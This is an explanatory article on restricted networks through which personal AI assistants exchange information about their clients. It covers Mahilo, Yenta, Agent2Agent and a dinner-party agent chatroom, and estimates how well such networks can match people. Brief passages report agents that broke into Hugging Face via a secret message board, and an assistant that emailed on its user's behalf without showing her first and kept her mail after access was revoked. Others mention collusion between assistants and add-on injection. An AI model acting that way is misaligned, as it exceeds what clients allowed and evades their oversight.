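# Restricted networks in which personal AI assistants exchange information about their clients

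## Personal assistants that talk to each other

A personal AI assistant is software that acts for one person over months or years and keeps information about that person. It may answer her email, book her travel and pay for her shopping. These assistants mostly deal with their users and with websites. Some developers want to add a channel between different people's assistants, so that one assistant can ask another what its user knows, wants or has to offer. A restricted network is such a channel with enforced limits on who may join, whom a member can reach, what a message may contain, how long anyone may keep it, or what an assistant may do with the answer.

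In *Your Agent Should Talk to Mine*, the developer of Mahilo, a protocol for messages between personal assistants, wants to know which friends have surfed at Gokarna, on India's west coast. Finding out means writing to some twenty people by hand. An assistant could instead send the question to those people's assistants, since each may already have access to its owner's calendar and messages.

Suppose that a woman wants company for a surfing trip to Gokarna in December. Her assistant knows her dates, her budget, how well she surfs and that she is recovering from a shoulder operation. It sends out only the place, the week and her level. Each assistant that receives the question compares it with what it holds about its own user, and most send nothing in return. One assistant's user is a man who will be there the same week. The two assistants work out which days overlap, and each asks its own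 user for permission to make the introduction. The two people learn who the other is only after both agree. The same sequence could find her a business partner, although in that case the question alone might reveal that she is thinking of leaving her job.

### Who takes part, and what each of them knows

The woman is the client, the person an assistant acts for. The vendor is the company that supplies the assistant or the model behind it. The operator runs the network or directory through which assistants reach each other. One company may be both vendor and operator. The man and his assistant together are the counterpart. A third party is someone who is mentioned in the exchange or affected by it but has no assistant taking part, such as the friend the man had promised to spend that week with.

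The client knows what she hopes for and whom she trusts, but not who else might suit her. Her assistant has far more information about her than a membership form would collect. *Your Agent Should Talk to Mine* points out that most people fill in their page on a social app once and never update it. An assistant that books meetings and drafts email, by contrast, picks up new facts about its client every day. From these facts it can write a profile, a summary of the client's wants, offers and traits for use in matching.

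How much the vendor can see depends on the design. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised investors a version of Muse, the assistant Meta had launched the month before, in which even Meta would be unable to see a client's content (*Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). The present version presumably gives no such assurance. Zuckerberg also expected businesses to pay Meta a fee on transactions that Muse helps with, which would give Meta a financial interest in what clients buy.

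An operator that cannot read any messages may still hold metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and how often. If the woman's assistant contacts the assistants of four divorce lawyers in one evening, the metadata alone suggests she is considering divorce. The counterpart wants to learn enough about her to judge the match, but he may also want something he doesn't admit, such as to sell her surfing lessons.

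Third parties have the least say in what assistants share about them. According to UNN's *Zuckerberg wants to create a giant online network of AI agents*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a Gizmodo article, researchers claimed that Muse keeps detailed, regularly updated files on every person in a user's life. If they are right, an assistant could give a network facts about people who never chose to have an assistant.

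People disagree about whether the assistant counts as a party in its own right. Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that she sees agents as representatives, like a publicist or a talent agent, rather than as copies of their owners. ("Agent" is a broader term for any AI system that carries out tasks with some independence.) Adam Pryor, a consultant who advises colleges on AI, warned in the same article that crediting these systems with too much agency leads people to outsource their own judgement. In this case, the counterpart will tend to treat a message from the woman's assistant as her word, even though she may never have seen it.

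What the assistant leaves out is therefore important. Mahilo's developer gives the example of an assistant that is asked about its client's availability when the client has a three o'clock appointment at a particular hospital. The useful answer is that the client is not free on Tuesday afternoon. Naming the hospital would be leakage, which means sharing information about a person that the purpose of the exchange did not require or that the person would not have agreed to share.

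### Open forums, agent teams and matching services

Moltbook, an open message board for AI agents, is the best-known place where agents of different owners have met. It went viral in February 2026. The site exposed some of its data, and Meta later acquired it. According to The Indian Express, its most popular threads have been workmanlike and technical, about software bugs, the limits of a model's short-term memory, and the permissions that agents hold. In September, one agent warned, and another agreed, that an agent which fetches an add-on by name can have code delivered into it through that name.

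Threads like these are little help to someone who wants a surfing companion. They are also weak evidence of what agents would discuss if left alone, because an owner can choose the subject of a post or dictate its text, and readers cannot tell when this has happened. The greater drawback for a client is that any fact her assistant posts on an open board reaches everyone there, including people who have no use for it.

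Chang came closer to a restricted network with a dinner she organised in New York in September 2026. While 22 founders and investors ate, 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. She limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and allowed the agents to share only what their owners had approved. The last rule probably depended on the agents' compliance, because it is much harder for software to check whether an owner has approved a particular fact than to block a link.

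Her own agent opened by inviting the others to state an "ask" and a "give", meaning a request for help and an offer of help, in effect a very short profile. Some agents offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful. Others misunderstood the "ask" and posed a question instead of requesting a favour. One looked for guests for its podcast, if their owners agreed, and another challenged the group to name a decision that agents could make together without their owners. Edmund Cuthbert, a founder whose agent took part, enjoyed the exchange but conceded that the agents "didn't achieve anything". The evening showed that agents with different owners can hold a conversation under house rules, but it produced no evidence that they can make a good match.

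Assistants on a restricted network answer to different people, so every message raises the question of what one person may learn about another. This distinguishes them from a team of agents that works for a single owner, even if the team exchanges thousands of messages. AI companies routinely divide large tasks among such teams. The OpenAI agents that set up a secret message board in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face were also a group of this kind, since they came from one developer and did not represent different clients.

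A matching service, such as a dating site, puts people in touch by gathering their profiles in its own database and comparing them there. Its operator therefore knows what every member is looking for, and one break-in can expose them all. On a restricted network, the assistants can keep their clients' profiles and exchange only questions and answers. An intermediate design uses a mediator, a neutral system that receives private information from several parties and returns only an agreed result. In the surfing case, a mediator might receive both calendars and return three dates.

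### From the software agents of the 1990s to Muse and Dots

People have hoped for such assistants, and worried about them, since the 1990s. Pattie Maes, who designed software agents at the MIT Media Lab, thought of them as extensions of the user. In an interview with Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, she argued that whatever an agent knew about its user should belong to that user alone. Her interviewer thought this naive. He replied that unless people configured their own agents or kept strict control of them, they would end up using the agent of a search engine or a bookseller, and their details would soon be for sale. Maes pointed to the Open Profiling Standard, a proposal from Firefly and Netscape that Microsoft later joined. The browser would store the user's details, and a website would have to specify which ones it wanted, so that the user could refuse. Yenta,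 an early system for introducing people through their agents, also dates from the 1990s.

*Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel, 1999), a joint study by privacy regulators in the Netherlands and Ontario, lists what an agent's file on its user might contain: habits and preferences, the numbers she calls most, contact details of friends and colleagues, the websites she has visited and the purchases she has made. The study describes two threats. The first is that the user's own agent might disclose too much. For example, an agent's query about concert tickets for a man named Bob Smith seems harmless, but adding his home address for delivery links a person at a known address to a particular interest. The second is that agents acting for others might monitor the traffic, mine the data or covertly try to extract information from the user's agent.

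The regulators worried even more about agents that users don't own but rent or receive from an organisation, because someone else could then monitor everything users do with them. They acknowledged that agents at the time were mostly smart search engines for commercial websites, but urged developers to build in protection at the design stage and let agents release identifying details only when a task clearly required them.

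Proposals from 2025 described assistants that stay online around the clock so that other people's assistants can reach them. Before a dinner party, for example, the host's assistant would ask the guests' assistants about allergies and dislikes, then suggest suitable recipes. One writer expected people to run such assistants on their own machines, because few would give a single company so much information about their lives. Another wanted the assistant to be a fiduciary, bound to put the client's interests above its own. In a related sketch, called background networking, AI systems would connect people who ought to know each other.

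The assistants that reached the public in 2026 came from companies, and the most prominent run on the companies' computers. Meta introduced Muse on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working when its user is away (The Indian Express, *OpenAI's Dots explained*). Both products give each assistant its own cloud computer. This is close to the arrangement that Borking and his colleagues feared most, though the vendors now offer controls over access and approval much like those the regulators advised. Instinct, an assistant from a start-up of the same name, works through ordinary messaging apps.

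According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, these products differ from Siri and its generation in that they act without waiting for a request. This matters for networking because an assistant that acts unprompted might find a possible introduction that had never occurred to its client. If she had to think of the question first, she could have sent it herself.

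### How many people use them, and whether their assistants can meet

Uptake has been fast by the vendors' own count. Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse, and that about a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal figures that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Shopping is the most common use. In November Meta extended Muse to Britain and Australia, and on the 24th it began adding it to Instagram's direct messages in five countries, as ETV Bharat's *Instagram Adds Muse AI Agent To DMs For Chat Summaries* (2026) reports.

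Dots has a narrower audience. The qualifying plans cost $20 a month for business customers and at least $100 for individuals, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Instinct admits people by invitation or from a waiting list. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* cites, at second hand, a source who said it had passed 100,000 users by mid-September. The totals for Muse and Instinct come from the companies, people close to them or firms that track app downloads, and they are weak evidence of how much people entrust to an assistant.

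Zuckerberg told the same investors that billions of Muses working together in a network could get more done for people and businesses, and that Meta wanted to create such a network "as quickly as possible". He did not explain how one Muse would address another or what it might pass on. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), however, existing safeguards keep users' information and logins on their own Muse's virtual computer, where no one else's Muse can access them. Meta's *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026) advertises connections to email, calendars, shops and property listings, but does not mention connections to other people's Muses.

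OpenAI plans a different kind of cooperation. Each user gets one Dot at first, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* describes teams of Dots that would later work together for that user. A Dot without an assigned task may do research in the background, but OpenAI has limited it to reading in that state, so it cannot send messages or look for a surfing companion on its own initiative.

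Neither company described a working channel between different clients' assistants in these announcements, but contact can still happen. Muse sends email once its client approves, and if the recipient's assistant reads the mailbox and drafts the reply, the two assistants are corresponding by email, which was not designed for them. Instinct can join a group chat when one member adds it, which exposes it to everyone else in the conversation.

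Two early incidents with Instinct suggest why limits on what assistants can do and what data they can keep would matter on a network. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton found that it had sent an email in her name before showing it to her. The text was unremarkable, but she disconnected her mailbox. Another user, Claire Vo, cut off its access to her Google account at 11 a.m. and still received a summary of her mail at 2 p.m. The assistant explained that it had kept earlier messages to search later. Al Bayan reports both cases as the users described them. If either assistant had been talking to another person's assistant, the message or the stored copy could have ended up with a stranger, where none of the client's settings would apply.

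Connecting assistants on a large scale would raise three concerns. First, private facts about clients and third parties may leak to people who do not need them. Second, assistants may collude, meaning that they cooperate in a way that harms someone to whom at least one of them owes a duty, or whom the law protects from such cooperation. For example, the assistants of two rival shopkeepers might agree on a common price. Third, the vendor, the operator or a sponsor may steer the network or its assistants to increase its own income at the client's expense, which is called commercial capture.

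## How such a network can be restricted

Each limit on a network guards against one or more of these dangers, but each also has a drawback, usually that some introductions are never made. For example, a rule that excludes strangers prevents a client from meeting the best match when that person is a stranger.

### Who may join

If joining takes only an email address, one person can run hundreds of assistants under different names, have each ask a slightly different question, and piece the answers together. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Checking that every member is a real person, for instance through a passport or bank account, makes extra identities hard to get and makes it hard for expelled members to return. But it means that someone holds a list of members' legal names, which hardly matters on a network of surfers but is sensitive on one for people with a rare illness.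 The check also shuts out people without papers, and it doesn't establish that members are honest.

A network can admit people only by invitation. Existing members then do the checking, and they may lose the right to invite if they bring in a swindler. New members don't have to provide documents. But people tend to invite people like themselves, so a woman looking for other surfers gains little from a network she joins through friends who don't surf.

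An operator can admit only assistants it has tested. This guards against software that ignores the network's rules or passes everything it receives to its vendor, which can happen even when the client is honest. Each new version needs a new test, which a small developer may be unable to afford. Testing an assistant also gives less assurance than testing ordinary software, because an assistant's answers depend on the wording of the messages it receives.

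### Whom a member can reach

The narrowest network connects only people who already know each other. Mahilo, the protocol described in *Your Agent Should Talk to Mine*, works this way. Users set permissions by role, such as close friend, work contact, acquaintance or relative, so one decision covers a whole group. A user can find out which of her friends has surfed at Gokarna, but she cannot meet anyone new through the network.

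Friends of friends are a much larger group. If she has 50 friends and each has 50 others, her question could reach up to 2,500 people, though shared friends will reduce the number. A shared acquaintance can vouch for either side. However, a question sent under a pseudonym is easier to trace to her in a small circle, where perhaps three people surf at her level and have December free.

A directory removes the need for any social tie. Van der Schaar's *The Agent Network* goes furthest, proposing one shared network for the agents of individuals, companies and governments. Its discovery layer would profile each agent by skills, knowledge and availability, and would constantly broadcast whether the agent is active or idle. This broadcast is useful for a firm's booking service, but for a personal assistant it would partly reveal the client's daily habits.

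Routing every message through a central hub gives the operator the most control. The operator can stop an assistant that contacts 500 people in an hour, or cut off a member after complaints. The operator can also see all the metadata.

A network can also restrict which incoming requests reach an assistant. Mahilo has a separate rule for these, which silently drops some of them before the receiving assistant has to judge them. The advantage is that the sender cannot tell a refusal from an absence, but an honest sender is left waiting for an answer that will never come.

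### What an assistant may do, keep and decide alone

On a tightly limited network, an assistant might be able to ask and answer questions and propose introductions, but not pay, sign or open links. A malicious message could then extract a fact or produce a wrong answer, but it could not empty an account. This is less convenient for clients, since two people planning a trip, for example, would have to book it themselves. Mahilo also lets a client limit her own assistant, so that it can read her mail but not send or delete anything. An assistant without access to her medical records cannot reveal them, however another assistant phrases its request. The network may also limit the content of messages, for example by accepting only fixed forms.

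A network can limit how long it keeps information. If it deletes every unanswered question after a day, nobody can build a profile of the woman from a year of her questions. But the man who decides in the second week that he wants company will never see her question, and a member who falls for a fraud has no record to show. Deletion is also hard to enforce. The operator can clear its own servers, but the other person's assistant may already have saved the information in its notes. Claire Vo had the same problem with her own assistant when Instinct kept copies of her mail.

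The strictest rule on approval requires the client's consent to every answer. This would catch many mistakes, but most people would soon approve everything without reading it. In Mahilo, the assistant may need to ask only once. When a friend's assistant wants to know whether the client is free on Saturday, her own assistant checks with her, then asks whether the answer should apply to all her friends. If she agrees, it stops asking. The developer argues, probably rightly, that nobody would fill in a table of permissions for every acquaintance. But a client who is happy to tell all her friends about her surfing weekends may not want to tell them about a job interview on a Saturday, and by then the assistant is already following a general rule. A sensible compromise is to require human approval only for steps that can't be undone, above all disclosing a name.

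### Yenta: matching without a central database

Yenta, a matchmaking system from the MIT Media Lab, is the most complete early attempt to combine these limits. *Political Artifacts and Personal Privacy*, Foner's 1999 doctoral thesis on the system, starts from the openly political premise that protecting personal information is almost always a greater social good than disclosing it. Foner wanted to show that designers who collect everyone's data in one place are making a choice, even if they claim it is technically necessary.

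Each user ran a copy of Yenta on a computer they controlled. The program scanned the user's email and files, grouped documents with similar vocabulary, and turned each group into a weighted list of keywords, which it treated as one interest. Users could delete useless interests. Office workers, for example, often got one made up of words such as "room", "date" and "schedule", because they arranged so many meetings by email.

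A new copy of Yenta had to find at least one other copy. It could broadcast a message on the local network, ask its user to name a machine running Yenta, or query a small central server. The server stored only the internet addresses where copies had recently run, not users' interests.

When two copies met, they exchanged keyword lists. Each copy multiplied the two weights of every word the lists shared and added up the products, so lists with the same prominent words scored highest. In Foner's illustration, the score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.9 is enough for one copy to record the other as sharing an interest. It then requested the lists the other copy had stored from its recent contacts, usually the last 20 to 100, and compared them using a lower threshold, such as 0.7. It queued the contacts whose lists passed and contacted them in order, starting with the most similar.

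Foner compares this to word of mouth. For example, Sally asks Joe about stereos, and Joe knows nothing about them but remembers that Alyson does. Each referral tends to lead somewhat closer to the right people, so a copy can find its group without examining everyone. A central matcher that compares every member with every other has to check n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n members, or about half a million pairs for a thousand members and 500 billion for a million.

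Each copy of Yenta compared the lists itself instead of accepting a match on another copy's judgement, because the other copy's information could be out of date or false, and because two users who each resemble a third may not resemble each other. For example, a cat lover's copy matches one whose user likes both cats and dogs, and that copy matches a dog lover's, but the cat lover and the dog lover have nothing in common.

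This arrangement avoided a central database of interests, but every copy had to give lists of interests to strangers. Users appeared under pseudonyms, each tied to a cryptographic key so that nobody else could take over the name. Yenta encrypted its traffic and mixed borrowed interests with the user's real ones. If a copy offered ten times as many interests as its user had, any single interest had a one-in-ten chance of being genuine. However, an observer who took part in many exchanges could pick out the interests that recurred every time. The first version also connected copies directly, so someone watching the network could see who was in touch with whom. Foner planned to hide this in a later release by passing messages through whole groups.

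Pseudonyms make it hard to know whom to trust. To address this, Yenta used attestations, which were statements that users wrote about themselves and other users signed cryptographically. Readers could accept an attestation if a chain of signatures led back to someone they knew, and they could set their copy of Yenta to ignore messages from people without suitable signatures. Because users carried their own attestations, a bad reputation would rarely be visible.

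If two users had unusually similar interests, Yenta sent both a message suggesting that they introduce themselves. Either could ignore the message, and each could set a minimum number of hours between suggestions. Yenta itself never revealed a name. The suggestions were meant to help people who follow a subject without posting about it, whom nobody would otherwise notice.

Foner simulated up to 1,000 copies, assigned each a random interest from a fixed set, and measured what share of its possible partners each copy found. The groups formed at an acceptable speed and remained stable. With 10 to 30 interests, storing 15 earlier contacts per copy was enough, and storing more than 35 brought little benefit even with many interests. The simulation supports the referral method, but it could not test whether people with a shared interest would want to meet.

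The pilot at MIT showed that copies of the software could find each other, form groups and relay messages, but it provided almost no evidence about the quality of the matches. At most 50 copies ran at any time, and Foner analysed 21 of them over about 25 days. These 21 read 12,773 documents, derived 2,592 interests and joined 89 groups. One copy accounted for 50 of those groups, so the other 20 averaged about two each. This was partly because the component for comparing documents still grouped emails by their headers and signature blocks. The software logged whether users accepted introductions, but the published table has no figure for this.

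Foner's thesis describes an attack in which someone surrounds one user's copy with many false ones. The victim's copy could then borrow only the attacker's invented interests as decoys, so any other interest it showed would have to be the victim's own. Foner suggested accepting at most 100 new identities a month from one internet address, which would make the attack take more work. The only solid defence he could find was to refuse anyone without an attestation from a trusted signer. That would impose a membership rule on a system designed to work without gatekeepers, and it might leave the user with nobody to talk to.

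### Background networking: a registry of wishes

Yenta could find people who resembled each other, which is not always what a client needs. A beginner who wants a surfing teacher gains little from meeting other beginners. The 2026 sketch called background networking would match people by what they want and what they can offer, so it could match the beginner with a teacher.

In this design, the client first gives an AI system access to sources such as her social media posts, search profiles and chatbot history. The system distils these into a private profile of her wishes and abilities, and may interview her about the points it is least certain of. She can also state a wish directly. A searchable registry then organises the wishes and offers of all participants, who may be individuals or existing groups.

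When other people's systems search the registry, they should see only enough to decide whether a match is worth exploring. For the surfing trip, the first stage might show the region and month, the second the exact week and her level, and the last her name. The network would need to limit how often anyone can search, because someone could otherwise work out the hidden details by trying one week after another.

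When the system finds a promising match, it notifies the clients. The sketch also allows the system to pass the match to other tools that take the first steps automatically. A builder who wants mutual consent would have to require the clients' approval before that point.

The registry is easier to search than Yenta's chain of referrals, but it collects many people's wishes in one system, even if that system reveals them only in part. The designers admit that they have not solved this problem. Entries that too many people can read invite surveillance and harassment, while complete secrecy could protect criminals, so they tentatively suggest a filter to control who can see which details. They consider the rest technically feasible with current systems, but they present no trial. They expect the network to be of little use while it has few members, so they propose starting with small communities.

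### The dinner chatroom: simple rules and half an hour

Dorothy Chang's dinner in New York put restrictions into practice on a tiny scale. She feared that the assistants might say something inappropriate, band together for a harmful purpose, or post so much that they crashed the site. Her half-hour limit restrained the posting. The ban on links removed one way to draw an assistant out of the room, and the rule that assistants share only what their owners had permitted was meant to prevent leaks. Her guest list determined who could join.

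According to The Indian Express, Chang read parts of the discussion aloud at the table, and the guests mostly agreed with the positions their assistants had taken. This review came after the discussion, so any remark an owner disliked had already reached 13 other assistants.

A time limit by itself does little to restrict such a network. The assistant looking for podcast guests offered to follow up "after the room", so contacts made in the half hour could continue where none of Chang's rules applied. The time limit also didn't restrict how long anyone could keep a record of the conversation, and The New York Times later saw a transcript.

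The article mentions no breach of the rules, but nobody had much reason to break them. The network consisted of 14 assistants in one room, and their owners had chosen to have dinner together. We can therefore infer little from the evening about a network of strangers.

### What Agent2Agent settles and what it leaves open

One assistant at the dinner complained that the agent economy still depended on email, a protocol from 1982. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an attempt to give agents their own channel. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

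An Agent Card is a small file that lists an agent's identity and skills, the address where it accepts messages, and how a caller must log in. The card's standard location is a fixed path on the agent's web domain, where any program can look for it. A program can also get cards from a registry or use a list of contacts that its builder entered in advance. These three options roughly correspond to making an agent reachable on the open web, through a directory, or within a circle of known people.

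After reading the card, the caller sends a message. The other agent may reply at once or open a task, which has its own number, history and status. The status shows whether the task is in progress, waiting for more input or authorisation, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Neither agent can see the other's internal workings, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists cooperation without such access among its goals. The counterpart therefore cannot browse the client's stored information, but her assistant also cannot check what the counterpart does with an answer.

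The builder still has to implement most of the restrictions. A2A lets an agent require credentials, but the builder decides who receives them and whether they represent a verified person, an invited guest or a tested product. Messages can contain text, files, links or structured data, so enforcing a rule like Chang's ban on links takes extra software. An assistant can use the status for missing input while it waits for its client's consent, but the status doesn't show whether a person or a program answered. Each task carries a history, so the builder also has to decide when to delete it.

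A company's agent card advertises a service, but a personal assistant's card might reveal what its client is going through by listing skills such as comparing fertility clinics. Ghumare advises developers to leave the card public and require a login only for messages, because new callers cannot discover an agent whose card they cannot fetch. Corti's *agent cards* require a login, which suits a supplier that already knows its customers. As a compromise, A2A allows a short public card and an extended one for callers who have logged in. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 also clarifies that the tasks an agent shows depend on who has logged in, so one counterpart should not see the client's dealings with another.

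### One introduction, from the first question to consent

Suppose the woman's network reaches friends of friends and uses pseudonyms, and an operator forwards encrypted messages that it cannot read. Her assistant sends the question about Gokarna to 60 others. The table shows what each side has learned after each step.

| Step | The woman's side | The man's side | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She approves the question | Her assistant holds her full profile but will send only the place, the week and her level | Nothing | Nothing |
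| 2. Her assistant sends it | 60 assistants have the question | His assistant knows that someone within two steps of him has this plan; he does not | Her account contacted 60 others at a certain time |
| 3. His assistant replies | Her assistant knows that one person may suit her | His assistant knows that it has offered a possible match | Which account answered |
| 4. The assistants compare dates | Her assistant knows the four days they share | His assistant knows the same four days | The two accounts are still exchanging messages |
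| 5. Each assistant asks its client | She learns that a suitable person exists, his level and the shared days | He learns the same about her | Nothing new |
| 6. Both agree | His name and contact details | Her name and contact details | The final messages, which suggest that an introduction took place |

Her assistant tells no one about her shoulder operation. The friend to whom the man had promised part of the week also learns nothing, although his assistant took that promise into account when it offered dates.

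Her vendor may know far more than the operator. If the vendor can read what its assistants process, it knows her plan from the first step. If the man uses the same vendor, it can also recognise the match at the third step, before either client hears of it.

Consent needs more care than the table shows. If the woman agrees first and her assistant passes this on immediately, the man decides knowing that she has said yes. If he declines and her assistant tells her, she learns that someone in her wider circle turned her down, and she may be able to guess who. A mediator could hold both answers and disclose them only if both were positive. A fixed deadline would also help. If the two had not both agreed within two days, both assistants would report that nothing came of it, so a refusal would look the same as no reply.

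### Central and decentralised designs

A central network is easier to build and search, but it tends to tie its members to the operator. A member who leaves loses her profile, contacts and reputation unless the operator lets her take them. The designers of background networking expect a decentralised version to be more portable. But in Yenta, where users kept their attestations and the key that proved their identity in one encrypted file, a user who lost the file and had no backup also lost her reputation, and no operator could restore it. A2A lets assistants from different vendors talk to each other, but a client whose card is on her vendor's domain will need a new address if she changes vendor.

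Central operators can handle abuse more easily. They can connect complaints from twenty members who have never met, suspend the account responsible, and require proof of identity before restoring it. In a decentralised network, each assistant has to protect its own client, and an offender blocked by one person can move on to another. Foner considered a code that could stop every copy of Yenta for at least a week if the system began to damage the internet, but it could not have been used against one swindler alone. To use it, several people, preferably in different countries, would have had to combine their parts of a key, so that no government could force one person to shut down the network.

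A central system can fail for everyone at once, and its records attract intruders and subpoenas. Foner's examples from the 1990s include the telephone company GTE, which accidentally disclosed at least 50,000 unlisted numbers, and Federal Express, which received several hundred subpoenas a day for its shipping records. If each client holds her own data, an intruder has to break into many computers, and a court has to send many orders. Decentralised networks can still have common weak points. If every assistant runs the same software, one flaw affects them all, and developers may add a central component for convenience to a design meant to work without one. Yenta sent usage statistics to a central server for Foner's research, and he warned that versions used outside research should not do this.

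Where the assistants run matters as much as how they are connected. Foner's design excluded any system whose users have to rely on computers they do not control. Muse and Dots run in their vendors' clouds. Their network would look decentralised if they exchanged messages directly, with no directory or hub, but a failure or break-in at one company could still affect every client it serves.

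## What clients can gain: introductions and better-fitted advice

A network of assistants could help a client discover people, groups or trades she did not know to look for, such as a stranger who will be in Gokarna the same week she is. It could also personalise advice by drawing on the experience of people she trusts. For example, a friend's assistant might tell hers that one surf school rushes its pupils. If she has a healing shoulder, that matters more than a four-star average from 300 strangers.

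The argument for using assistants to find matches between clients depends on four assumptions: many worthwhile matches go unfound because looking for them takes too much effort, assistants know enough about their clients to recognise such matches, assistants can examine far more pairs of people than the people themselves could, and clients will act on what their assistants find. All four have to hold. For example, even a perfect search doesn't help a client who ignores the result.

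### The cost of looking

Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, calls online dating and matchmaking "a form of labor" (Hindi, 2026, *Can AI improve your dating life?*). She was commenting on agents that talk to each other to find compatible friends, colleagues and partners for their users. Finding a tenant or a business partner takes the same labour.

People stop searching when the next enquiry no longer seems worth the effort. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would make an excellent business partner for the woman, and that she needs a minute to judge each candidate. Finding one would take her 100,000 minutes on average, or about 42 working weeks, so she settles for someone she already knows. If software does the first check of each candidate with almost no effort from her, she can realistically find an excellent partner.

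Trade can take similar effort. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, points out that a business may not list every version of its product on its website, so a customer with an unusual request has to telephone. Two agents could have that conversation with little effort.

It is plausible that people miss good matches, but nobody can count how many. How much they lose depends on the alternatives. A woman who misses the ideal surfing companion may have nearly as good a week with her cousin. Someone with a rare illness who wants to talk to a person who has had the same operation has no such substitute, and would gain much more from an introduction.

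### What an assistant can recognise

An assistant can easily check whether two people's dates overlap or a price fits a budget, but it is much harder to tell whether the two people will like each other.

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested this with speed dating. Single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and of what they wanted in a partner, then spent four minutes with each participant of the opposite sex. A machine-learning model trained on their answers predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how readily people desired others, and 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them. But it could not predict how much one person desired another beyond these general tendencies, which is what a matchmaker most needs to know.

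An assistant with years of a client's email has more information than a questionnaire provides, and finding a companion for a surfing trip requires less accurate matching than finding a romantic partner. However, more data may not help much. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues of "digital twins", language models meant to answer as a particular person would. Each twin had more than 500 of that person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' responses and the real people's was only 0.20, which means the twins' responses accounted for about 4% of the variation. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual.

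Wellyanto and colleagues gave their system ten years of one author's messages, then asked the author's friends and colleagues to tell the system from the author in text chats. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. The system also won seven of ten separate rounds against a friend who was imitating the author. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Sounding like someone is also a different skill from knowing whom they would enjoy meeting. The researchers cite a related test that is more useful for assistants, in which systems that looked things up in a person's old messages reproduced opinions and preferences better than systems trained to copy the person's style.

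Some dating companies match people using AI that imitates them. On Volar, one of the apps a reporter tried for *Are AI clones the future of dating*, AI copies of users went on "first dates" with each other. On another app, the reporter's copy replied "Crunchy cheesy bliss!!!" when a woman mentioned mozzarella sticks.

Annie Liang, an economist at Northwestern University, has worked out how far errors in such copies limit a search. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) treats a personality as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Everyone else lies at random within a distance of 1 from the client, and closer people suit her better. A clone is a person's true position plus a random error. The client can either meet a few random people and choose the closest, or let a platform compare clones and accept its top match.

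If personality has a single trait, the closest match among *m* people someone meets in person is at an average distance of 1/(*m* + 1). On the platform, the average distance stays above a minimum however many members join, because two clones can match perfectly when their errors cancel a real difference between the people. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, that minimum is about 0.11, so meeting eight people in person gives a closer match on average than a platform with infinitely many members. Liang proves that there is always a number of in-person meetings that does better than an infinite platform, and that this number falls to two when personality has enough dimensions.

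The result for many dimensions is less damaging than it sounds. With 100 traits, the formula puts a random person at an average distance of 0.990 and the better of two at 0.985, so two meetings do only slightly better and neither method finds anyone close. The model also adds the same error for every trait while keeping all the people within the same distance, so errors outweigh real differences as more traits are added. It also assumes that people judge each other perfectly when they meet.

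A client can also combine the two methods. In the model, people whose clones are close tend to be closer in reality, so two people from an assistant's shortlist should suit her better than two chosen at random. But the model is evidence against letting the assistant make the final choice.

Liang also compares two groups that differ only in how much data the platform has on them, and finds that the client's match comes from the data-rich group more than half the time. On a real network, a client who tells her assistant little may therefore get fewer introductions than an equally suitable person who tells it everything.

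### Fifty million pairs

Among 10,000 clients there are 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 possible pairs. If 1 pair in 100,000 is worth introducing, the network contains about 500 good pairs. If the assistants' screen catches 99% of these and wrongly passes only 0.1% of the rest, it will suggest 495 good pairs and about 49,995 bad ones, so only about 1% of its suggestions will be right.

Each suggestion goes to two people, so the average client receives about ten. At least nine in ten clients get no good match. If each person spends ten minutes on each suggestion, clients spend a total of about 34 hours for every good introduction. That may be worthwhile for finding a co-founder, but hardly for finding company on a surfing trip. For half the suggestions to be right, the screen would have to wrongly pass only about 1 bad pair in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

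A second screen can filter out many of the bad pairs before anyone contacts the clients. Suppose the assistants in each remaining pair exchange a few more details, and this check keeps 90% of the good pairs and 1% of the bad ones.

| Stage | Good pairs left | Bad pairs left | Share that is good | Possible matches per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 500 | 49,994,500 | 0.001% | 9,999 |
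| After the first screen | 495 | 49,995 | 1% | 10 |
| After the second screen | 446 | 500 | 47% | 0.2 |

Now nearly half the suggestions are good, and most clients receive none. The numbers also support the staged disclosure that background networking proposes. Thousands of other assistants may see what an assistant reveals for the first screen, so that information should be harmless even in bulk. About ten see what it reveals for the second, and roughly 99 in 100 of those assistants represent the wrong people.

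The second screen helps only if it uses new information. If the woman's profile wrongly describes her as an expert surfer, both screens will pass the same unsuitable companions. For romance, the speed-dating study suggests that the most useful information may not exist until two people meet, so a short meeting has to be the last screen.

### Assistants that shop and trade

In principle, software can search millions of pairs of clients. The best evidence on whether an assistant does this well comes from markets, where researchers can count the money gained.

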